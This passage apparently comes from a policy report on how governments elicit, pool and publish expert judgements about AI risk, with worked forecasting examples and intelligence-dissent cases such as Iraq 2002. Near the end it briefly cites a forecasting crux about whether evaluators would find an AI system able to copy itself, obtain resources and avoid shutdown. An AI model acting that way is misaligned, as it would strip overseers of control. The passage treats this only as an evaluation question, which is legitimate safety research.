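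When experts answer anonymously, a junior researcher can disagree with a Nobel laureate, and the laureate can change his mind without embarrassment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that repeated rounds also clear up disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently.

The main danger is that experts converge for bad reasons. If someone moves from 20% to 50% only because the panel's median was 50%, the final round looks like agreement but contains less information than the first. Organisers can guard against this by asking people why they moved and by publishing the first answers next to the last. Delphi also takes months of coordination, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and a new model may come out in the meantime.

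### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a variant of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other but don't have to agree.

In the first stage, each expert studies the evidence and answers alone. To estimate a quantity, she gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, her best guess, and how sure she is that the truth lies between the two limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends this four-part question to reduce overconfidence. In the second stage, a facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and the experts compare evidence and check whether they read the question the same way. In the third stage, they answer again in private. The organisers then combine the second answers mathematically.

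Before combining the experts' ranges, the organisers have to make them comparable. Suppose one expert's best guess is 40 attacks a year, and she is 60% sure the number is between 20 and 80, while another expert has given a range he is 90% sure of. The organisers can multiply the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 10 to 100. This is a rough adjustment because it assumes her range would widen in proportion to her confidence, and nobody asked her whether it would.

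### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert's judgement equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke thought an expert's weight should depend on demonstrated performance, and his classical model assigns weights on that basis.

1. Staff write ten or more test questions from the experts' field. Staff know the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For each test question and each real question, every expert gives three values. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third.
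3. Staff score her calibration on the test questions. The score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were exactly right would do at least as badly as she did.
4. Staff score how informative she is. Narrow ranges earn more than wide ones.
5. Staff multiply the two scores to get her weight, or give her no weight if her calibration is below a cutoff. The pooled estimate is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

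With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect about one answer below her lowest value, nine between her lowest and middle values, nine between her middle and highest values, and one above her highest. An expert whose counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1 gets a calibration score of about 0.97. If the counts are 5, 5, 4 and 6, more than half of the expert's ranges missed the truth, and her score is about 0.00001. Her ranges may be much narrower than the first expert's, but not by enough to offset such a low score, so she has practically no influence. A few experts often end up with nearly all the weight.

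Good test questions about AI are hard to find, but a government testing institute can draw them from its own unpublished results. For example, it could ask panellists what share of the tasks a model completed in a recent test. An expert who does well has shown that she understands current models and knows the limits of her knowledge, though she may still have no special insight into AI in 2028.

### Five answers and three pooled estimates

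Suppose five experts answer the 2028 question about months-long AI research projects with 10, 20, 60, 70 and 80%. There are three common ways to pool their answers.

| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 48% |
| Median | The middle answer when all are in order | 60% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn each p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). Take O, the nth root of o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ. Turn it back into a probability, O ÷ (1 + O) | about 45% |

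For the third method, the odds are 0.11, 0.25, 1.5, 2.33 and 4. Their product is 0.389, and the fifth root of that is 0.828. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.828 ÷ 1.828, or 45%. On the American scale, the mean is a "roughly even chance" and the median is "likely", so the choice of formula changes which phrase the minister reads.

The mean makes sense if staff think one of the experts understands the problem correctly but have no idea which. It doesn't respond much to extreme answers. If the most sceptical expert said 0.1% instead of 10%, the mean would fall only from 48% to 46%.

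The median doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are, which protects it from typing errors and from experts who exaggerate to sway the result. But when a panel splits into two camps, one person's answer can determine the median. If the expert who said 60% changed her answer to 30%, the median would fall from 60% to 30%, while the mean would fall only to 42%.

The geometric mean of odds treats the difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 as large. If the most sceptical expert said 0.1% instead of 10%, this estimate would drop from 45% to 24%. That is sensible if she knows something the others don't, but not if she just tends to give extreme numbers. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled estimate zero whatever the other experts think, so organisers have to forbid it.

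An advantage of the geometric mean of the odds is that it gives the same result whether staff update each expert's estimate before pooling or update the pooled figure. Suppose a new result doubles all five experts' odds. The geometric mean gives 62% either way, while the ordinary mean gives 60% if staff update each expert first and 65% if they update the pooled figure.

None of these methods can give a figure outside the range of the experts' answers, although the right figure is sometimes outside it. If three experts start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves her to 70%, someone who knew all three pieces would be at about 93%, but all three methods give 70%. If the experts had instead all moved to 70% after reading the same report, 70% would be correct. Some forecasters therefore push pooled estimates away from 50% when they think the experts have different information.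 This is risky for questions about AI, because the experts share so much of their evidence.

### What the forecasting record shows

Researchers usually judge a set of probability forecasts by the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps used in the earlier example of rounding:

> Brier score = [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (p_N − x_N)²] ÷ N

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given in each forecast, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

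The best-known study of expert judgement is Philip Tetlock's. From the 1980s to the early 2000s he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from nearly 300 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-read outsiders. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. A minister should therefore hesitate to rely on one eminent adviser, though the study is weaker evidence about what a well-run panel can do.

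A later tournament tested that directly. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, had university teams forecast hundreds of events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others, won using volunteer forecasters, and did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. Its organisers gave forecasters brief training in probability, had some of them work in teams, gave more weight to those with good records, and moved the pooled forecasts further from 50%. They found that their best forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, mostly stayed good from one year to the next.

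Cooke's method depends on experts who do well on some test questions also doing well on others. Abigail Colson and Cooke checked this for about 30 panels by calculating weights from most of the test questions and applying them to the rest. In most panels, performance weights scored better than equal weights on a combined measure of calibration and narrowness of ranges. The advantage came mainly from much narrower ranges, while calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse, so a government that worries most about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights. The check was also not independent, since Cooke invented the method.

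Some AI questions closely resemble those in the tournament. "Will a developer release a model that scores above 80% on this test by June?" has a clear answer within months, and forecasters can look up how fast scores have risen before. The tournament's lessons probably apply well to such questions. The 2028 question is further away, concerns something that has never happened, and may have no agreed answer even afterwards. Forecasters who answer it get no practice on similar questions. Estimates of catastrophes differ even more from what the tournament tested.

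### From benchmark scores to risk figures

Anderson-Samways and Delaney used the IDEA protocol in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*. They asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy whether a project led by the US government would be the first to build and acquire a defined level of advanced AI. The participants were to assume that somebody in the United States would reach that level first, by 2035. They saw data on who had developed earlier technologies, including the computer and the atomic bomb.

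The average answer was 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the policy experts 40%. On average, participants were 90% sure that the right figure was between 11% and 61%. That range runs from "very unlikely" to "likely" on the American scale, which is reasonable for a question of this sort. It shows how unsure the typical participant was, but not how much the eleven best guesses differed.

Panels have also tried to work out how much harm a given test result implies. A minister can't tell from a model's score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, how many companies criminals will rob. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the research organisation SaferAI. SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts to assume that a criminal group attacking a large company had a 25%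 chance of producing working malware without AI. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each, they estimated the group's chance of producing working malware if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve.

The organisers invited 20 people. Seven answered every question, but the organisers discarded two sets of answers because those respondents had misread what was being asked. The other five gave estimates of 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75% for the hardest puzzle. The mean is 58%, which is more than ten points from every individual estimate.

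The experts discussed the puzzles in two separate groups. One group thought that a model able to solve them would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that solving tidy puzzles is little guide to writing real malware, which is messier work. On the easiest puzzle, the five experts' answers before discussion were all within ten points of each other. By the hardest, the two groups' average answers before discussion were more than 30 points apart. Two hours of talk may have drawn the members of each group toward a shared view, or the harder puzzles may have brought out a disagreement that was there from the start. Five people are too few to tell. In either case, the reason for the split is more useful than the 58%, because it suggests an experiment. Murray and colleagues recommend trials that directly measure how much AI helps people with the real task.

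SaferAI's next panel had the much harder job of estimating the parts of a ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a small or medium-sized company's files and demand payment. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated ten factors, including the number of attackers, how often each one attempts an attack, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They did this for five levels of AI ability, which made about 50 estimates per expert, each with a range, and repeated all of them after a workshop.

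The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. The model multiplies its factors, so errors compound. Estimates that are 50% too high on each of four factors produce a total about five times too high. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

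The same team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times larger using the human experts' figures than using the model's. The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the human ones, as expected when one model writes all five sets of answers and would make the same errors in each. Lorenz and Fritz propose panels like this as a cheap substitute for human ones. A government would have an extra reason for caution, because the model supplying the estimates might be closely related to the one being assessed.

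### Estimates of rare disasters

Estimates vary much more widely when panels forecast catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

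A later survey shows how much disagreement a figure like 0.3% can hide. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. When answers vary this much, the combined estimate depends heavily on the formula used. If three experts answered 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, their mean would be 0.44%, but the geometric mean of their odds would be 0.11%.

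*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) asked experts and superforecasters about malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. Respondents had to assume that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write exceptionally powerful attack code, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. They estimated the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The first survey wave had 21 respondents. The median expert said 41% and the median superforecaster 15%, both at least three times their estimates without the AI advance. The researchers also calculated expected damage from the answers about attackers' abilities and intentions, and the top of each 90% range was ten to a hundred times the bottom.

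The same experts gave different answers when the question changed. Halstead and Righetti used the experts' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm without the AI advance to calculate an expected loss of about $2.4 billion a year from the first big attack. When asked about all such worms together, the median expert put the expected loss at about $15 billion. The second question covers more attacks, but the biggest ones should cause most of the damage, and the researchers find the higher figure implausible. A likely cause is the 0.095% chance that the median expert gave to losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between about $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected loss. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but the expected loss depends on which one they give.

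In the largest of these panels, a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated that, if organisations took no further measures against AI risks, 18 of the 24 would each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Among the most severe risks, dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%.

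In these estimates, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The financial threshold is much the easiest to reach. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of a 2017 worm could have come close to it. It is also unclear what overall risk the 18 figures imply. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The categories overlap, so the experts may have thought the overall risk was far lower, but anyone who wants their view of it should ask for it separately. Saeri and colleagues say that the averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

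### Does pooling turn guesses into a precise guess?

Sceptics complain that a panel of people who don't know the answer produces a number that looks informed. Arithmetic partly supports them. The mean of a panel's forecasts always gets a Brier score at least as good as the panellists' average score. If the research projects in the 2028 question appear, the five invented experts will average 0.35 and their mean forecast will score 0.27. If they don't, the scores will be 0.31 and 0.23. The same rule would hold for five people who had never heard of AI, so the better score is no evidence that a panel knows anything. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

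Large panels can also look more precise than they are. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% figure in the Delphi study runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows roughly how much the average might change if another group of similar experts answered. The interval would be just as narrow if all the experts had been misled in the same way, because the other group would be misled too.

One of the few cases where an AI panel's judgements can be compared with a known answer suggests that this does happen. The 77 people who estimated the epidemic risk also predicted the result of a randomised trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from summer 2025. The median prediction was that 12% of the first group and 27% of the second would complete all three core tasks.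 In fact, five of 76 (6.6%) and four of 77 (5.2%) did. The prediction for the second group implied about 21 successes, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

Superforecasters came closest for the AI group, with a median of 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40%. The differences between respondent groups were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. For pooling, it matters more that every respondent group's median was too high. Adding a hundred similar respondents would have made the pooled figure more stable but not more accurate.

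Halstead and Righetti defend pooling by arguing that both systematic and random errors tend to cancel across individuals. Systematic errors cancel when they differ from person to person, as when one expert is always gloomy and another always cheerful, but not when the whole panel leans the same way. Staff cannot simply correct for a shared lean, because it changes with the question. These respondents overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, while most participants in the July 2025 study expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, although an existing OpenAI model could already do so.

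Giving more weight to the best predictors might help a little. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 respondents who had been most accurate on 12 questions with known answers, an approach similar to Cooke's method. Those respondents' median for the epidemic risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents, which is a small difference relative to a 200-fold spread.

The complaint is still a poor reason to go back to asking one expert. An official who had consulted a typical virologist about the trial would have heard 40% instead of the panel's 27%, with no sign that others disagreed. The false precision comes mostly from printing the pooled figure alone, which staff can avoid with almost no extra work. For the 2028 question, they could print all five answers, name the formula used to combine them, and say how much of the experts' evidence was the same.

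They should also ask the two experts who said 10% and 20% how they read the question. If those two had added up the hours of everyone on the team and the other three hadn't, a clearer definition might bring the answers closer. If everyone had read it the same way, a pooled estimate of 48% would not match the opinion of anyone on the panel.

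## Recorded dissent: printing the minority view

The five experts who answered the 2028 question split into two camps, but a pooled estimate of 48% doesn't show the split. An assessment body can instead use recorded dissent, which means printing the minority's judgement and reasons in the same assessment as the majority's.

A recorded dissent shows readers that analysts disagree, which a wide range of probabilities can hide. If a body puts the chance of an event between 10% and 80%, the reader can't tell whether all its analysts are unsure, or whether half are fairly sure the event will happen and half are fairly sure it won't. Unlike a devil's advocate, who argues a case on request, a dissenter puts her own name, or her agency's, to a view she holds. A leak can also reveal a sincere disagreement, but the leaker chooses the excerpt and the other side can't reply on the same page.

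### Forms and the law

The shortest form of recorded dissent is a footnote in which an agency rejects a particular sentence. Alternative-view text runs to a paragraph or more, which leaves room to explain the reasons. In a named split, the main text lists the agencies that hold each view. This suits questions without a clear majority. A minority report is a separate chapter or document written by the members in the minority. It gives them the most space, but readers can easily skip it.

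American law requires the National Intelligence Council to produce National Intelligence Estimates "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community" (U.S. Code, *National Intelligence Council*). The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes an older wording that required such views only "whenever the Council considers appropriate", so Congress has since removed that discretion.

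The rule has gaps that matter for AI. It covers the council's estimates, so it doesn't bind the Super Intelligence Force, even though Jay Clayton leads the force and oversees the council. It protects only the views of intelligence agencies. CAISSI isn't one, so it would have no legal right to print an objection to an estimate of a frontier model, even if its staff had run the only good test. The rule also doesn't mention public summaries, one of which caused much of the trouble in the best-known case.

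### Iraq, 2002

In September 2002, senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes before voting on whether to authorise war. The council produced it within weeks. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

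The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. The US intelligence community's *Key Judgments* (2002) include its alternative view in full. INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it did not find "a compelling case" that he had a comprehensive programme. It thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted so many of them, had tested them in ways better suited to rockets and had done little to hide the purchases. It refused to predict when Iraq would have a bomb because it did not see the necessary work happening.

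The Energy Department dissented only in part. Its analysts also thought the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme, but they agreed that the programme was under way.

The text of these dissents is more informative than a count of the agencies that dissented. INR wrote that it accepted the technical judgement of the Energy Department's experts, so the two objections to the tubes were not independent. But their shared opinion came from the government's best specialists on nuclear technology. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still believed in the programme, so a reader testing the main judgement also had to ask about the other evidence.

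The council released an unclassified white paper to the public the same month, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later compared it with the classified version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee found that officials had removed qualifications and dissents, each time making the threat seem greater. The white paper left out the Air Force intelligence director's objection that Iraq's new drones were mainly for reconnaissance. It also dropped phrases such as "we judge", which made assessments read as facts. Officials told the committee's staff that they had done this "purely for stylistic reasons".

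The white paper mentioned the dispute over the tubes but attributed the minority view to "some" specialists, as an article reposted by Global Policy Forum shows. Without the Energy Department's name, readers couldn't know that the doubters included the people who understood centrifuges best. The White House released excerpts of the classified version in July 2003, according to the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, four months after American troops entered Iraq.

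National Journal (2006) reported that President Bush did receive the dissent. In early October 2002 he was given a one-page summary of the estimate, which included the view of both dissenting agencies that the tubes were for conventional weapons. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), his officials had already spoken publicly in early September as if nobody disagreed about the tubes, and they tried to discredit the opposing analysis once it became known.

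Another dissent was hard to find. INR called the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but the remark appeared on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes. In January 2003 the president repeated the claim to Congress, citing the British government, and the White House later admitted that he should not have.

After the invasion, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Nuclear Conclusions* agreed with INR that the intelligence had not supported the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This is a good reason to print minority views, but it doesn't show that minorities are usually right, because people remember the dissents that events vindicated. A lack of dissent can also badly mislead readers who take it as confirmation. The estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and no agency recorded an alternative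 view on that in the key judgements, but searchers later found no stockpiles.

### The origin of COVID-19

American agencies have never agreed on whether the first human COVID-19 infection came from an animal or a laboratory, so they have published which agencies hold which view instead of a joint answer. The table combines the ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (August 2021), its declassified report of June 2023 and a council memo of January 2025.

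| Date | Infected animal more likely | Laboratory incident more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | The council and four agencies | One agency | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | The council and four agencies | FBI, Energy Department | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | The council and four agencies | FBI, Energy Department, CIA | Apparently one agency |

The 2023 report shows the strengths of this form. ODNI (2023) explained that the agencies differed mainly in how they weighed intelligence reports against scientific publications and how they treated the gaps in both. The FBI and the Energy Department had reached the same conclusion for different reasons, so new evidence could undermine one agency's case and leave the other's intact. ODNI also reported that all the agencies considered both origins plausible and judged that China had not developed the virus as a weapon.

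But none of the agencies gave a probability. An agency that thinks a laboratory incident 52% likely is grouped with one that thinks it 90% likely, and apart from one that thinks it 48% likely. The CIA's switch in 2025 may therefore have reflected only a small change in its estimate. According to CBS News, a CIA spokesperson said the agency had "low confidence" in its new view and still considered both origins plausible. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* notes that, according to press reports at the time, the change did not result from new intelligence.

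The public also can't judge how much the largest camp knows about viruses, because ODNI has not named the four agencies in it. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos* reports that ODNI released the January 2025 memo in June 2026 with the CIA's statement of low confidence blacked out. The redaction was odd, because the CIA had given reporters the same statement 17 months earlier.

When an agency reports a split, the most useful thing it can add is what evidence would resolve it. According to an October 2023 memo quoted by Hart, for example, information that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would be "a significant factor" in favour of a laboratory origin. Intelligence collectors then know what to look for. In January 2025 the agencies also planned an independent study by outside experts, though it is unclear whether they set it up. Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence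 chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion as of June 2026.

### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua, 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelans whom his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. The act applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so it mattered a great deal whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang.

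The intelligence council had already judged in February that it most likely was not. In a second memo, dated 7 April, the council wrote that Nicolás Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States, Michigan Public (2025) reported when the memo became public.

CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* quotes the FBI's partial dissent. FBI analysts agreed with the main assessment but thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them to destabilise other countries, including the United States. The agencies disagreed largely about whether to believe migrants in American custody. The FBI relied on statements from seven of them, some of whom may have had reasons to make things up, according to a New York Times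 report relayed by Latin Times. Most other agencies didn't find such statements credible.

This is the best written of the three dissents. The council explained in half a page how analysts had judged the sources, and it listed developments that could change their minds, such as transfers of weapons to the gang. CSIS adds that agencies tend to overvalue the evidence they collect themselves, and the FBI was closest to these interviews. A testing institute may also overvalue its own tests.

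According to CSIS's account of leaked emails, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the council in March to "rethink" its first assessment. In April he wrote that officials needed to do some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". Policymakers often ask analysts to look again, and new interviews with migrants had come in since February, but new evidence can't excuse rewriting for the political reason Kent gave. Gabbard's office called the New York Times report on the emails false. The final memo kept the main conclusion.

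In May, a week after the memo's release, Gabbard fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said they had opposed the president but gave no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on analysis that suited the president's agenda.

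Collins and Langan-Riekhof led the council that wrote the majority view, while the dissenting agency's position was closer to the administration's. Recorded dissent protects a minority of agencies from the majority, but it can't protect either side from their political superiors. By law, the director can dismiss the council's members at will. An analyst who remembers the firings might write the next estimate so vaguely that nobody needs to dissent.

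### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the panel that advises the chair of the International AI Safety Report, including a procedure for dissent. The chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to consensus. If they fail, the chair decides what the report will say. The secretariat then shows the panel a near-final draft, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix.

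A separate rule requires the writers to acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree. A summary of a debate among unnamed experts is useful, but no particular person is accountable for it, whereas a panel member who signs a footnote can be asked about it later.

Only members of the advisory panel, who are nominated by governments and international organisations, can record dissent in a footnote, not the scientists who draft the text. This puts a country that dislikes a paragraph in a better position than a researcher who thinks her co-authors have misread the evidence. The rules originally covered only the first two versions of the report, but the UK government's official summary, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still included the option when officials updated it in July 2025.

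Panel members have hardly used the option to record dissent. The interim report of May 2024 ends with a short section of differing views, in which a panel member objected that the report's language made humanity's prospects look bleak whatever anyone did. The objection is about tone and includes no alternative estimate. The full reports of 2025 and 2026 have no such section and mostly present disagreement as a range of expert opinion. For example, the 2025 report says that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. A minister who reads this can't tell how many experts hold each view or what they disagree about.

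The UN's scientific panel tells readers even less about dissent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) says that it represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell whether anyone disagreed, who they were, or what they disagreed about. A year earlier, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissenting opinions. It also proposed letting an advisory council change the report's language by a two-thirds vote, which would make such notes more necessary, since the council could overrule the scientists on their own findings.

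### Does printing dissent help?

The case for recording dissent rests on three premises, each true some of the time: dissent carries information, printing preserves it, and readers use it.

The main objection to the first is that agencies can use dissent to protect themselves from blame. An agency that objects to every alarming estimate can say afterwards that it warned against panic, and if the alarm proves justified, most people will blame the majority.

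Suppose a minister thinks an estimate is 80% likely to be sound. One agency dissents from 50% of unsound estimates and 10% of sound ones. If it dissents from this one, she should lower her figure to 44%. A second agency dissents as a precaution from 60% of unsound estimates and 50% of sound ones. If the dissent came from this agency instead, she should lower her figure only to 77%. She would learn almost nothing from it, even though the second agency catches more of the unsound estimates.

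An assessment body can discourage agencies from dissenting just to protect themselves in case the majority is wrong. It can require each dissenter to state its own likelihood, which staff can score if the outcome becomes known, and it can publish a count of how often each agency dissents. It could also accept a dissent on likelihood only when the dissenter's figure calls for a different word on the official scale, so that ministers don't spend time on a disagreement between 60% and 65%.

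Sincere dissent may also improve the majority's own thinking. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had small groups discuss a problem with one member who either sincerely disagreed or played devil's advocate at the researchers' request. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Groups with a devil's advocate did less well even when they knew that she privately held the view she was defending.

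These experiments support having a real dissenter in the room more than printing her view. The participants heard somebody argue in person, while a minister may see three lines at the foot of a page. The researchers also counted and rated ideas but did not check whether estimates became more accurate. Still, the right to print an objection probably helps the dissenter in the room, because her colleagues have a reason to answer an objection she could otherwise print.

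The second premise, that printing a dissent preserves it, failed in the Iraq white paper. The remedy is to require any public version to include each dissent from the classified one, with the agency's name. If the reasons are too sensitive to publish, officials can still print that the Energy Department disagrees about the tubes. Dissent can also disappear earlier, during coordination, if an agency drops its objection in return for a softer verb. Readers then never learn that there was a disagreement.

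The third premise is the weakest, because many readers skip dissents. According to later press accounts, only a handful of senators read the full classified estimate on Iraq before they voted. Dissents can go unread even inside the intelligence agencies. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* reports that the Senate committee faulted the CIA for sometimes paying too little attention to other agencies' objections. An assessment body can print a dissent directly below the judgement it disputes instead of on page 84, but readers may still ignore it.

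Readers who do notice a dissent may choose whichever view suits them. This seems to have happened in the deportation cases. In the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), lawyers for the migrants complained that the government had relied heavily on an FBI report in court without submitting the council's contrary memo. The complaint comes from the opposing side, but the temptation to submit only the favorable view is obvious.

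Choosing the minority view isn't always a mistake, though. A president would have been right to trust the Energy Department on the tubes, because it employed the centrifuge experts. But when a reader chooses a view because it is convenient, printing both views lets other people see what she ignored. The migrants' lawyers could compare the council's memo with the FBI's report, and the Senate committee could compare what INR had written with what officials had told the public. So a recorded dissent may be most useful to courts, legislators and later investigators, even if the minister it was written for never reads it.

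### When neither side moves

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle a disagreement about AI risk in a project it published in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried about the risk and 11 who were not, most of the latter superforecasters, and had them read, argue and forecast together for several weeks. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which the world's population or economy stays tiny for a very long time. Neither group moved far from where it started, and the final median was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the unworried.

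The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown. Based on the participants' own figures, learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

This is a strong argument for recording disagreements about AI, though it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that discussion will resolve them. The two medians differ by a factor of more than 150, and a government could not learn why from a pooled figure. The search for questions was useful even though the best one would settle so little, because it showed that the groups disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030. A government that waited for the evaluators to report before deciding would probably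 face much the same argument afterwards.

### A dissent on the 2028 question

The 2028 question should be easier, since it has a deadline and concerns a single kind of achievement. The five experts answered 10, 20, 60, 70 and 80%. Suppose staff have checked that all five read the question the same way, and the assessment body adopts the view of the three with the higher answers, that it is likely (55–80%) that an AI system will complete such a project by the end of 2028. Directly below, it could print this:

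> **Alternative view of two panel members (names and employers)**
>
> We judge it very unlikely (5–20%) that by 31 December 2028 an AI system at any developer will have completed a research project that would take four skilled people three months, with no human decisions after the choice of topic. Our separate answers were 10% and 20%. We accept the majority's forecast that the time horizon will keep doubling about every four months, but we dispute that it measures the ability in question. Testers calculate it from tasks with clear instructions and a score at the end. In a long research project, people lose much of their time on ideas that look promising for weeks and then fail, and they have no score to show when they should stop. We expect AI systems to go on with such ideas for too long. Our confidence is low because we have not seen the developers' unreleased models. We would change our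 estimate after a trial that gave AI systems ten research projects, each of which would take a skilled person three weeks, on topics that people outside the developers had chosen. If by 31 December 2027 the systems had finished at least three without human decisions, and specialists who did not know who had done the work judged it sound, we would raise our estimate to about 55%. If they had finished fewer, we would lower it to about 5%.

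The dissenters accept the trend but dispute one premise, so the majority knows what it has to answer. They also name a trial that a government could fund. Their figures are consistent if they give the trial a 20% chance of success, because weighting 55% by 20% and 5% by 80% gives 15%, which is midway between the dissenters' two answers.

Staff should ask the majority the same thing. Suppose its members, who average 70%, give the trial a 60% chance of success and would move to 80% if it succeeded and 55% if it failed. Success would reduce the gap between the camps from 55 points to 25, but failure would reduce it only to 50, because the majority would still think the event more likely than not. If its members would think so even after a failure, they must be relying on something other than current systems' ability to do three-week projects, perhaps a belief that the next generation of models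 will be very different. The editor should find out what it is and print that too.

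## Secrecy: judging evidence that others cannot see

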